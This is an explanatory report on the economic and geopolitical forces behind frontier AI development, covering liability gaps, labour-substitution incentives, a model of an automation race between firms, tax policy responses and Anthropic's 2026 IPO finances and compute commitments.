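# Economic and geopolitical drivers of frontier AI development and their response to regulation

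## What drives frontier AI, and what would it mean for it to respond to regulation?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. A general-purpose model can write, program, read images and answer questions on almost any subject, whereas most earlier AI programs did one job each. The companies that train these models, called frontier developers, are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China, and a few others.

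Few companies develop frontier AI because the work is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a research survey by an international group of experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars in data, staff and compute. Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips, which developers use to train models, run experiments and serve customers. Nvidia designs most of the chips. Microsoft, Amazon and Google own large data centres and rent out the capacity, and Google also trains its own frontier models. These suppliers earn more when developers train larger models, regardless of which developer leads. *Artificial intelligence* (Le Quesne, Counsell and Sin, 2026), a literature review for New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation, describes a market that tends toward a handful of firms because fixed costs are high, serving one more customer costs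 little, and chips, data and skilled researchers are scarce.

Investors have covered the younger companies' losses, hoping for very large profits later. Governments regulate the developers, buy from them and want the leading ones in their own countries. Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, which produced 64.5 percent and 24.2 percent of the notable models of 2024, according to the *International AI Safety Report*.

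### The incentives

Labour substitution is the replacement of paid human work with AI. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence, the goal in its charter, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) write for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all jobs. In *The future of AI is already written*, they explain the commercial logic using the example of cleaning rooms. Even a better vacuum cleaner needs a person in every room, whereas a manufacturer could build a thousand robots that work by themselves and clean a thousand rooms at once.

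AI can also raise productivity, the output of an hour's work, without replacing the worker. *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) distinguishes the two incentives using two imaginary tools for aircraft maintenance. One talks an untrained person through each repair, so the airline no longer has to pay for a certified mechanic. The other reads the diagnostic data and recommends tests to a trained mechanic, who can then take on harder faults. Both save the airline money, but only the first makes the mechanic's training less valuable. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson think leading firms see more profit in tools like the first. They may be right, but a short version of the paper, *Building pro-worker AI* (2026), describes the evidence about where the industry puts its effort as anecdotal.

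Governments that expect AI to make their rivals richer or better armed also have reason to want the technology sooner, and to hesitate over any safety rule they think other countries will not match.

### Why a developer spends too little on preventing accidents

A factory that empties its waste into a river saves the cost of treating it but leaves people downstream with dead fish and dirty water. Economists call this an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the one who makes the decision. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) note in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* that the remedy here is simple, since the government can tax the pollution. If the tax equals the harm (a Pigouvian tax, after the economist Arthur Pigou), the factory's owner takes the damage to the river into account. AI also creates externalities. When someone uses a model to make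 fake intimate images of a real person, the harm falls on that person and doesn't appear in the developer's accounts.

The same arithmetic applies to accidents. Suppose an extra round of testing costs a developer $30 million and lowers the chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point. The testing prevents $100 million of expected harm, so it is worth doing. But if the developer expects to pay for only a fifth of any damage, the testing saves it just $20 million, and a manager who looks only at profit will skip it. In general, a developer that pays a share *s* of the damage will take a precaution only if *s* times the harm prevented exceeds the cost. If *s* is one fifth, it will skip every precaution that would prevent between one and five dollars of harm per dollar spent.

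A developer might pay for only a share of the harm its model causes, because often nobody can trace the harm to a particular design choice, and courts have not yet settled how to divide responsibility among the developer, the company that built an application on the model, and the user. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) considers the extreme case for firms that deploy AI agents. In the paper's model, as these firms' liability approaches zero, they cut spending on checking the agents' work to the feasible minimum.

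A company may also be unable to pay the damages it owes. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof", because the threat of a larger judgment does not deter it. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds the problem acute among young companies that sell automated legal help, which can serve thousands of people with very little capital. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) considered which frontier developers could survive a bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, while smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. For OpenAI and Anthropic, survival depended on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster. Both have grown a great deal since 2025, so their ability to pay damages of that size is now less of a concern.

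Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, puts more weight on the race for market share and on spillovers from safety research than on insolvency, which he had expected to be the main problem. A developer that pays for a better safety method bears the whole cost, while its rivals can copy the result. He also distinguishes harm to customers from harm to third parties. Customers who get hurt can stop buying, which gives the developer some reason to take care even without a lawsuit. Third parties can't do this, so the gap between private and social cost should be widest for large, rare accidents that harm them.

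Paying customers do not entirely close the gap either. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that run chatbots. Safer behaviour saves the agencies money, but the provider recovers only part of that saving when it bargains over fees, so it may invest too little in safety. The analysis covers everyday errors, such as bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, but not catastrophes.

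Innovation also has positive externalities. Bryan and Teodoridis point out that an inventor rarely captures the full benefit of an invention, because later inventors build on it for free. A developer that paid for all the harm it caused but collected only part of the benefit would innovate too little. The case that developers take too little care is therefore much stronger than the case that they move too fast overall. The second claim also depends on how the harms compare in size with the uncollected benefits, and nobody has measured either with confidence.

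### Five kinds of response

Responsiveness is how much AI development changes when a rule, tax or subsidy changes. Economists often express responsiveness as a ratio of percentage changes. If a tax raised the price of compute by 10 percent and developers then used 2 percent less of it, the responsiveness of compute use to price would be 0.2 (ignoring the minus sign). But "AI development" is too broad to have one such number, because a rule can change at least five things.

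| What changes | What one would measure | A measure aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Pace: how fast capabilities grow | The time it takes models to reach a given level of ability | A cap on the compute in a training run |
| Direction: which kinds of AI developers build | The mix of tools that replace workers and tools that assist them | A tax change that makes hiring cheaper relative to software |
| Location: where developers train and run models | Each country's share of compute and of leading models | Export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips abroad |
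| Safety work: how much of it developers do | Staff, money and compute that go to it | A minimum safety standard |
| Disclosure: what developers reveal | Published safety plans and incident reports | A reporting duty |

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) shows how one of these, disclosure, can change without the others. The law sets transparency requirements for incident reporting and for developers' safety frameworks, the documents in which a company states which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A developer can publish its framework, file its reports and still keep its pace, training its next model on schedule with the same number of chips. Publication might affect the other things indirectly, for example if a thin framework embarrassed a company into hiring more testers. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety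 Report 2026* judged it too early to tell how such laws would affect company practice or actual harm.

Other rules affect several outcomes at once, and some affect the wrong one. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety level raises investment in safety, but a strict one also cuts profits, which might slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. A strict rule in one country may send developers to another, leaving the worldwide pace of development and level of safety roughly unchanged. So a claim that regulation "does not work" on AI should specify what the regulation failed to change.

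### Capability research and safety research

Capability research makes models able to do more, while safety research makes them less likely to cause harm. Safety research includes alignment (getting a model to do what its developer intends), evaluation (testing for dangerous abilities or behaviour) and monitoring (watching the model in use).

These definitions are hard to apply. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model toward the answers they prefer. This teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also turns a raw text predictor into an assistant that people will pay for, so it is unclear whether to budget for it as safety work or product development.

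In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much safety tests overlap with tests of general ability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions, and used principal component analysis to find the single scale on which the models differed most. That scale accounted for about 71 percent of the variation and gave each model a capability score. Then they checked whether the models that ranked high on capability also ranked high on common safety tests. The rank correlation was 78.7 percent for MT-Bench, a conversation test that they count as a measure of alignment, and 62.1 percent for Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models. The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average, so these two "alignment" tests were about as closely related to general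 ability as the capability tests were to each other. A company could raise its score on them by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to.

The models in that study are now old, and a correlation across models is evidence more about the tests than about any one research project. Still, a government that subsidised "safety research" and judged it by such scores could end up paying for capability research. Ren and colleagues would reserve the term "safety research" for goals that are measurably distinct from general capability, and *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) had earlier recommended that safety researchers improve safety relative to capability. This standard would exclude work that makes models both safer and more capable, some of which may well prevent accidents. For example, Bryan and Teodoridis expect that competition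 to build better coding assistants may produce more controllable models as a by-product.

### Two theses

How far can policy change any of this? Two answers stand opposed.

Barnett and colleagues argue that "hard physical constraints combined with unavoidable economic incentives" have already settled the course of AI, and they cite a history of inventions that separate people made at nearly the same time. They limit the claim to technologies that give adopters quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages, and they allow that governments may be able to delay or regulate such a technology, though not forgo it. Their company, Mechanize, has a commercial stake in the conclusion, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Drago rejects the determinism in a reply, *Technocalvinism*, and argues that people can choose to develop some technologies ahead of others.

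On the other view, policy helps create the incentives. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the tilt toward automation to what firms and developers stand to gain, to the influence of past investment, and to an ideology in computer science whose highest goal is machines that exceed all human abilities. Legislatures can change some of this. One of the paper's nine proposals would bring the taxes on hiring and training workers closer to those on buying equipment and software, which would change how employers weigh a person against a program. Le Quesne and colleagues find that the economic literature also leans toward shaping the direction of AI rather than slowing it. Sceptics doubt that governments can steer it so precisely. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) draws on a critique by the economist Joshua Gans and objects that millions of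 business decisions shape a technology's effect on jobs in ways that planners cannot predict.

The two theses conflict less often than their wording suggests. A ten-year delay would be consistent with Barnett and colleagues' thesis, although it would matter a great deal to a worker of 55 or to a team that needs time to test a model. None of the nine proposals from Acemoglu and colleagues limits the growth of capabilities. Both sides could be right about pace and still disagree about direction, where evidence could count against either. Barnett and colleagues' thesis would be much weaker if governments had held back a technology for decades even though it had large, quick advantages and no good substitute. Acemoglu and colleagues' thesis would be hard to defend if developers kept building the same products after substantial changes in taxes and liability.

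## Why is replacing human labour such a strong incentive?

Most income in a modern economy is pay for work, so a machine that could do the work would have an enormous market. American employers paid wages and benefits at an annual rate of $16.3 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *National Income* (2026). Labour's share of national income was 61.5 percent in late 2025, calculated from figures in the Federal Reserve's *Distribution of National Income* (2026), with the rest made up of profits, rent, interest and other income.

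Companies still spend very little on AI compared with what they spend on staff. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the prospectus it filed in October to sell shares to the public (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026). Of that, $11.6 billion came in the second quarter (The Tribune, *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit*, 2026), which would amount to about $46 billion over a full year. American corporations alone spent $9.9 trillion on their staff in 2025 (U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, *National income*, 2026). Anthropic's annualized worldwide sales equal about half a percent of that sum, and ten developers of the same size would still take in less than 5 percent of it.

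Developers point to this gap when they describe their market. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus values the world's knowledge work at $40 trillion a year. Mechanize measured its market by total wages, which it put at about $18 trillion in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide, according to a 2025 Fortune article.

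These are sales pitches, and no developer could collect such sums. An employer replaces a worker only if the AI costs less than the wage, and competition between developers lowers the price further. If AI did a $50,000 job for $5,000, the developer would receive a tenth of the wage, and the rest would go to the employer or, through lower prices, to its customers. Still, a tenth of $40 trillion is $4 trillion, more than 80 times Anthropic's current annual rate of sales. Even investors who don't believe in full automation could find that attractive.

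Full automation would be worth even more. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) explains why with two equations. The first describes the output of today's economy as *Y = A F(K, L)*, where *A* is technology, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, and *L* is labour. Companies can build more capital but can't manufacture people, so labour is the bottleneck, which is why wages have risen so much since the Industrial Revolution. If AI and robots could do everything a person can, the equation would become *Y = A F(K, L + M)*, where *M* is the new machines. Companies could build as many of these as they liked, so labour would no longer be a bottleneck and output would grow faster, but workers would compete with machines that get cheaper every year. Korinek assumes such machines in order to study their effects, so the equations don't show how soon anyone will build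 them.

### One task at a time

When studying partial automation, economists usually treat a job as a set of tasks. An accountant, for example, enters invoices, checks them against the bank statement and reassures clients worried about a letter from the tax office. In Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's model, firms assign each task to labour or capital, whichever does it more cheaply. As the price of AI falls, firms use it for more tasks, starting with those that are easiest to hand over.

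People who did the automated tasks lose work, but cheaper production leaves firms and customers with money to spend elsewhere, which creates demand for other workers. New technologies also create new tasks. When machines displaced farm workers from the nineteenth century on, growing industries needed clerks. Writing for Project Syndicate in 2019, Acemoglu and Restrepo argued that these offsetting changes had been missing for three decades and that AI was likely to make matters worse. They worry most about "so-so" technologies, which displace workers without saving much. The usual example is supermarket self-checkout, where the customer does the cashier's job and the shop gains too little to hire anyone else.

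One reason a firm would prefer a tool that replaces a worker to one that helps her is that the payoff is easier to see. Suppose a company employs ten people to answer complaints. A program that handles half of the complaints alone lets the company stop paying five of those employees, and the saving appears in the next month's payroll. A program that helps each person answer twice as many complaints saves nothing until the manager cuts staff or finds a good use for the spare hours. If the program also improved the answers, it might keep some customers from leaving, but the manager would not find out until much later and would struggle to prove that the program was responsible.

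In practice, the same tool can help some workers and replace others. Cognition, a software company, sells a coding agent called Devin that reportedly lets one senior engineer do the work of a team of five, which would replace the other four.

Anthropic's plans lean toward work that a model does alone. Franzen's *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (2026) reports that the company's prospectus describes millions of autonomous collaborators on assignments that last weeks. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) explains that most of the company's customers pay by how much they use the models. Under this pricing, a developer should earn more when a model does a whole assignment than when it occasionally advises the person doing it.

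### An automation race between firms

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that employers can also lose when they replace workers, because workers are also customers. Their model builds on the task-based model and has several identical firms selling to the same market. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving in wages but bears only a fraction of the lost sales, because the worker spends less at every firm.

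In a hypothetical example, five equal firms each decide whether to automate. Automating saves a firm 10 but destroys 15 of consumer spending, a loss the five firms share equally at 3 each. The firm that automates is therefore 7 better off, while the other four lose 12 between them, so the group loses 5 overall. Because automating makes a firm 7 better off whatever the others do, all five automate. Each then saves 10 but loses 15, 3 from each firm's decision, and ends up 5 worse off than if none had automated.

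Foreseeing this doesn't help the owners, because a firm that holds back still loses the sales that its rivals' layoffs destroy and also gives up the saving from its own layoffs. An agreement among the five would not last either, since each would gain 7 by breaking it.

A tax can change the decision. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas set it at *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*), where *ℓ* is the spending destroyed and *N* is the number of firms. This equals the damage that falls on rivals, which in the example is 15 × 4/5 = 12. A firm that automated would now save 10, lose 3 in sales and pay 12 in tax, so it would keep its workers. The tax does not block automation that benefits the firms as a group. If automating saved 20, a firm would still gain 5 after the tax and lost sales. It would therefore automate, as it should, because the 20 saved exceeds the 15 of spending lost.

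In the full model, a firm can automate some tasks and leave others. It automates the easiest tasks first, and the cost of automating each further task rises at a rate *k*. If *s* is the saving per task, a firm that maximises only its own profit automates a share (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its tasks, while the share that maximises all the firms' combined profit is (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. The gap between these shares grows with the number of firms, and is zero for a monopolist because it bears every lost sale itself. Competition therefore makes the outcome worse, and better AI can too. If a machine produces more than the worker it replaces, each firm automates further to take market share from the others, but these gains cancel out when all the firms do so.

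### Why basic income, profit taxes and retraining leave the incentive in place

The same invented numbers show what other policies would do.

| Policy | Gain to one firm from automating | Result for each firm if all five automate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | Loses 5 |
| Basic income that adds 4 to every firm's sales | 7 | Loses 5 |
| 25 percent tax on profits | 5.25 | Loses 3.75 after tax |
| Retraining that restores half of the lost spending | 8.5 | Gains 2.5 |
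| Automation tax of 12 | −5 | No firm automates |

A basic income raises a firm's sales by the same amount whether or not it automates, so it doesn't affect the decision. A 25% tax on profits leaves the firm three quarters of the gain from automating, so it still has reason to automate. Retraining slightly increases a firm's incentive to automate, because the firm loses fewer customers, but it also makes automation less harmful. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that retraining narrows the gap between how much firms automate and how much would be best for them collectively, but closes it only if displaced workers recover all of their lost income. If those workers moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, and the right policy would be to subsidise automation.

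Scott Santens, who advocates basic income, objects to the result on it in *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs*. He points out that the model defines basic income as a constant, which can't affect anyone's behaviour. He thinks a real basic income would let people retrain or hold out for a better job, so it would restore some of the lost earnings, just as retraining does. He is right that the result follows from the definition, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn against applying it to every design of basic income. But he would still need to show that a basic income gets displaced workers back to their old earnings. His evidence is Alaska's yearly payment to residents, which economists found had no effect on overall employment. This suggests that the payment did little harm, but it doesn't show whether people who lost their jobs recovered.

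### How much depends on the assumptions

The logic of the race is sound, but how much it matters depends on numbers that nobody has measured. For illustration, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume that AI costs 30 percent of the wage, that displaced workers recover 30 percent of their income, and that workers spend half of their income on the products of the industry that employs them. With many firms, the industry then automates twice as much as would maximise its joint profit. The last assumption is a strong one, since few insurance workers, for example, spend half their pay on insurance. If workers spent 5 percent of their income on their industry's products, the same formula would give only about 5 percent more automation than would maximise joint profit.

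Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that looking at a single industry understates the problem, since layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all the others. A national government should count those losses, but it should also count what happens to the money that firms save. The basic model assumes that owners spend none of it in the industry. The problem shrinks if they spend some of it there, and with the illustrative values above, it would vanish if they spent half. The model also leaves out the central bank, which would normally cut interest rates when spending fell.

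The five-firm example also depends on the AI being only moderately cheaper than a worker. Suppose the wage was 20 and the AI cost 10. If the AI's cost fell to 2, each firm would save 18 and lose 15, so the five would be better off automating together. Firms might still automate too many of the hardest tasks, but owners as a group would no longer want to stop. Workers would want to stop, and the disagreement would then be mostly about how to share the gains.

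The assumption of slow re-employment has better support. Studies of past layoffs find large, lasting losses of earnings, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas see little sign so far that AI will be different. The assumption of a closed economy is harder to defend. A firm that sells mostly to foreigners loses few customers when it dismisses workers at home. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that a country that taxed automation without other countries doing the same could push it abroad, and they suggest international coordination or a border charge like those in climate policy.

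### Taxing machines and steering technology

An automation tax would be new, but governments already influence the choice between a worker and a machine. In their Project Syndicate article, Acemoglu and Restrepo criticise governments for taxing labour while subsidising equipment, for example by letting companies deduct the interest on loans or write off a machine faster than it wears out. Suppose a worker costs a firm 100 before tax, and software that does the same job costs 110. If the tax is 25 percent on the worker and 5 percent on the software, the firm pays 125 for the worker and 115.50 for the software. It buys the software, even though the worker costs less before tax. With equal tax rates, it would keep the worker.

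Equal tax rates would remove a bias toward machines, whereas a robot tax deliberately adds a cost to them. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022) found that the best robot tax rate falls to zero over time, as displaced workers retire and young people choose their occupations knowing what machines can do. Any such tax requires a measure of how much a firm has automated, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll and purchasing records. That might work when a bank closes a call centre, but it would work less well when automation lets one engineer do the work of five, because an inspector would have to decide how many people the firm would otherwise have hired.

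Acemoglu and Restrepo want governments to go further and steer AI toward creating new tasks for people. AI could analyse each pupil's progress so that a teacher can adapt the lesson, or enable a nurse to tailor treatment to each patient. They doubt that the market will develop such uses on its own, for much the same reasons as Acemoglu gives in his 2026 paper with Autor and Johnson.

The main objection, which the American Enterprise Institute shares, is that governments would steer AI badly. *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer*, by the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, points out that the inventor of the laser was still looking for uses for it several years later. To identify a harmful AI tool, an official would have to predict whether it will help workers or replace them, how it will affect productivity, and what later inventions it will lead to. The group also expects the largest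 developers to shape the rules in their own favour, because they know far more about the technology than regulators do.

The think tank's historical example is the telephone exchange. Operating a switchboard was among the most common jobs for American women until AT&T introduced mechanical switches. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that operators often lost their jobs and were less likely to be working years later, and that those who found work tended to earn less. Younger women who entered the labour market later did not suffer in the same way, because other employers hired them without a large fall in wages. The think tank concludes that governments should let the technology spread and help the people it displaces.

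That is a reasonable lesson, but the episode can't show that steering fails, because no government tried to steer telephone switching. It shows that a local economy could absorb the loss of one occupation. If AI took over work in accounting, customer service and programming within the same few years, the next generation would have fewer other occupations to enter. The objection about knowledge is also much weaker against some policies than others. Officials who judge individual tools have to predict their effects, but a legislature can tax workers and software at the same rate without doing so.

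### What has happened to jobs

Forecasts of job losses differ too much to be useful here. *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers* (2025), from Senator Sanders's office, used ChatGPT to analyse the federal government's job descriptions and estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. In 2024, Acemoglu said that AI could do only 5 percent of jobs.

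Reports from individual companies are more concrete. Block, a payments company, cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the roles unnecessary. Salesforce replaced 4,000 customer-support agents with AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that technology companies laid off more than 100,000 people in 2025, and that AI was a main reason in over half of the cases. These explanations deserve some caution, because crediting AI for layoffs makes a chief executive sound more impressive than admitting to having hired too many people.

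AI may hurt entry-level workers first. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point to early signs that it is affecting them more than other workers, citing *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 working paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. This fits the task-based model, since employers tend to give beginners the routine tasks that AI handles best. The pattern could also have other causes, such as a slump in hiring at software companies that had expanded too fast.

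National totals show no widespread displacement so far. American employers' spending on pay rose by 4.8 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed. Labour's share of national income was 61.4 percent in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and 61.5 percent in the third quarter of 2025. In 2025, the Centre for Future Generations' *Preparing for AI labour shocks should be a resilience priority for Europe* found that unemployment in the European Union had fallen slightly to 5.8 percent, even though organisations that used AI were advertising 12 percent fewer jobs of other kinds. These totals would not reveal job losses confined to a few occupations, and they tend to change late.

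Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a more specific test. A technology that cuts costs normally raises profits, so an industry with both mass layoffs and falling profits would be hard to explain without something like the race they describe. They suggest looking at customer support, software services and banks' back offices, but accept that displacement has not yet reached the scale at which the effect would show.

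## Do productivity and revenue gains sustain the spending on AI?

The large cloud companies spend several times as much on data centres as the leading AI developers earn. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) reported that their capital spending would reach nearly $700 billion that year. Capital spending pays for things that last for years, in this case mostly chips, buildings and power equipment. The Financial Times later put the combined plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at about $725 billion, 77 percent more than they spent in 2025. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans.

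Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its prospectus of 26 October, gave the public the first full accounts for either Anthropic or OpenAI. Until then, the public had only press estimates and the revenue figures that the companies chose to announce. American securities rules require an auditor to check the annual accounts in a prospectus, but not the accounts for part of a year. OpenAI has still not published full accounts. In September, Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion.

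| | Amount | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending of the four cloud companies, 2026 | About $725 billion | Company plans |
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Audited annual accounts |
| Anthropic's revenue, January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | Interim accounts, no audit required |
| OpenAI's revenue, annual rate in September 2026 | Near $70 billion | Press report, unnamed sources |

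The gap is smaller than these figures suggest, because frontier developers use only part of the equipment. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 percent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Including Google's and Meta's frontier teams, the total is probably still below half. Many of the other chips run smaller developers' models or the systems that select posts and advertisements on social media.

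The equipment also earns money for several years. If it lasts five years, replacing what was bought in 2026 would cost $145 billion a year, before electricity and any return to investors. Anthropic's compute bill was about $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. At that rate, Anthropic would spend $40 billion a year, and the cloud companies would need nearly four customers of that size to cover the annual replacement cost.

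### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic's revenue grew 47 percent, from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Growth was slower than in the second quarter, when revenue more than doubled. The company made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter, but had an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the loss largely to $5 billion of compute secured at short notice, which costs more than compute under long contracts.

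The much larger net loss, about $104 billion over nine months, is a poor measure of how the business is doing. Anthropic had borrowed money through convertible notes, which are loans that investors can swap for shares. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* explains that when the company's value rises, the notes become worth more to their holders, and accounting rules record the increase as a loss for Anthropic.

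Selling access to Claude already brings in more money than it costs. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and took in $16.3 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that the company kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, and 66 cents after also subtracting marketing and the fees it pays to partners that resell Claude. A year earlier, those figures were 12 cents and 2 cents. Research is therefore the main reason for the operating loss. Without research spending, Anthropic would be very profitable, at least until its customers switched to a better model.

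Investors were willing to pay for that research. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering at $83 a share that raised $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company. Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares to companies that make chips or rent out compute, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft (Anthropic, 2026). The shares closed their first day 17 percent above the offer price, even though American stock indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The two sales, plus the cash and short-term investments it held in June, would give Anthropic nearly $250 billion. Anthropic will spend some of this money with the suppliers that bought shares, so they could lose both an investment and a customer if its growth disappoints.

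### What customers get for their money

Revenue shows that customers are buying AI, but they may be doing so before they know how much it helps. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang compared the code programmers write with the software they release. AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

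A lot of extra code can produce few extra releases because writing code is only part of the work. Suppose a team needs 100 days to release a program and spends 30 of them writing code. The other 70 go to deciding what to build, testing it and fixing what breaks. If AI cut the writing time to zero, the team could release a program every 70 days, which is only 43 percent more often. To gain more than that, it would have to speed up the other work too.

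Profits show a similar lag. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were extending their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. A survey can't establish that AI caused a change in profit, and companies that were already benefiting may have made larger gains without changing that share. Still, the results suggest that many customers are paying for AI without yet seeing a gain in profit.

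AI could make the United States richer by more than it cost and still lose money for the people who financed it. Epoch AI expects total capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or about 3 percent of American output. A lasting 1 percent rise in American productivity would be worth roughly $330 billion a year. If investors collected all of that gain, they would recover a year's spending in about three years. They won't, because competition passes much of it to customers.

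### Why investment runs ahead of the gains

Investors pay for expected profits, which can be large even if success is unlikely. A project that costs $50 billion and has a one-in-ten chance of earning $1 trillion has an expected return of $100 billion, though it might add nothing to productivity before the outcome is known. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its IPO offer price, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. That is about 22 times its annualized third-quarter sales, so buyers were paying mostly for future profits.

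Fear of falling behind also drives the spending. A cloud company that builds too much can rent out its spare chips at a discount, but one that builds too little has to turn customers away and will lose some of them to long contracts with a rival. In April, Axios found that even record spending was not buying enough compute to meet demand. This shortage is better evidence that the spending is justified than any forecast, although part of the demand comes from developers who are spending investors' money.

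Developers also have to order compute long before they use it. Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, and the company links the improvement to buying capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Spending in late 2026 therefore reflects forecasts of demand in 2027 and 2028. These forecasts can be too high or too low. In the third quarter of 2026, demand exceeded the capacity Anthropic had ordered, and the expensive short-term compute it bought helped lower revenue to about $1.70 per dollar of compute.

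Epoch AI doubts that leading AI developers can keep expanding their compute at the current rate for many years. OpenAI has roughly quadrupled its compute each year, while the world's total has tripled. If the two leading developers started with 20 percent of the total and their share grew by a third each year, they would hold about 40 percent after two and a half years and 80 percent after five. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the world's total. For it to keep quadrupling, capital spending would have to more than double every year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. AI could improve even then, since chips would still get better and developers could still train new models with the compute they had.

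### How commitments make a delay costly

By November, Anthropic had committed to $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute, with some payments due as late as 2045. It owes Google at least $114.5 billion and Amazon at least $110 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five contracts with the largest stated amounts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. That is about one and a half times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

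Anthropic can pay such bills only if its sales keep growing, and it expects better models to bring in those sales. If it delays a model, it still has to pay the bills. It also owes its lenders interest on schedule, and they already see some risk. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade. Shareholders have paid a price that assumes fast growth. If a delay made the share price fall, Anthropic would have to sell a larger stake to raise the next billion dollars, and its employees' shares would lose value.

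These contracts oblige Anthropic to pay for chips but not to train models on them. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes the company's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it can direct to research or to customers. Because customers want more compute than Anthropic can supply, chips freed by a postponed training run could serve them instead, and revenue might even rise for a while. The loss would come later, if a rival released a better model and customers switched. Lock-in should therefore produce much stronger resistance to a rule that stops a company from selling its models than to one that delays the next training run. However, Anthropic says in its filing that if its needs change, some of the infrastructure it has leased may suit them poorly.

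Some of the contracts are also binding only for a short time. SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, will charge about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, which is more than a third of the $103 billion a year. Either side can end that arrangement on 90 days' notice once the initial periods expire in January and March 2027.

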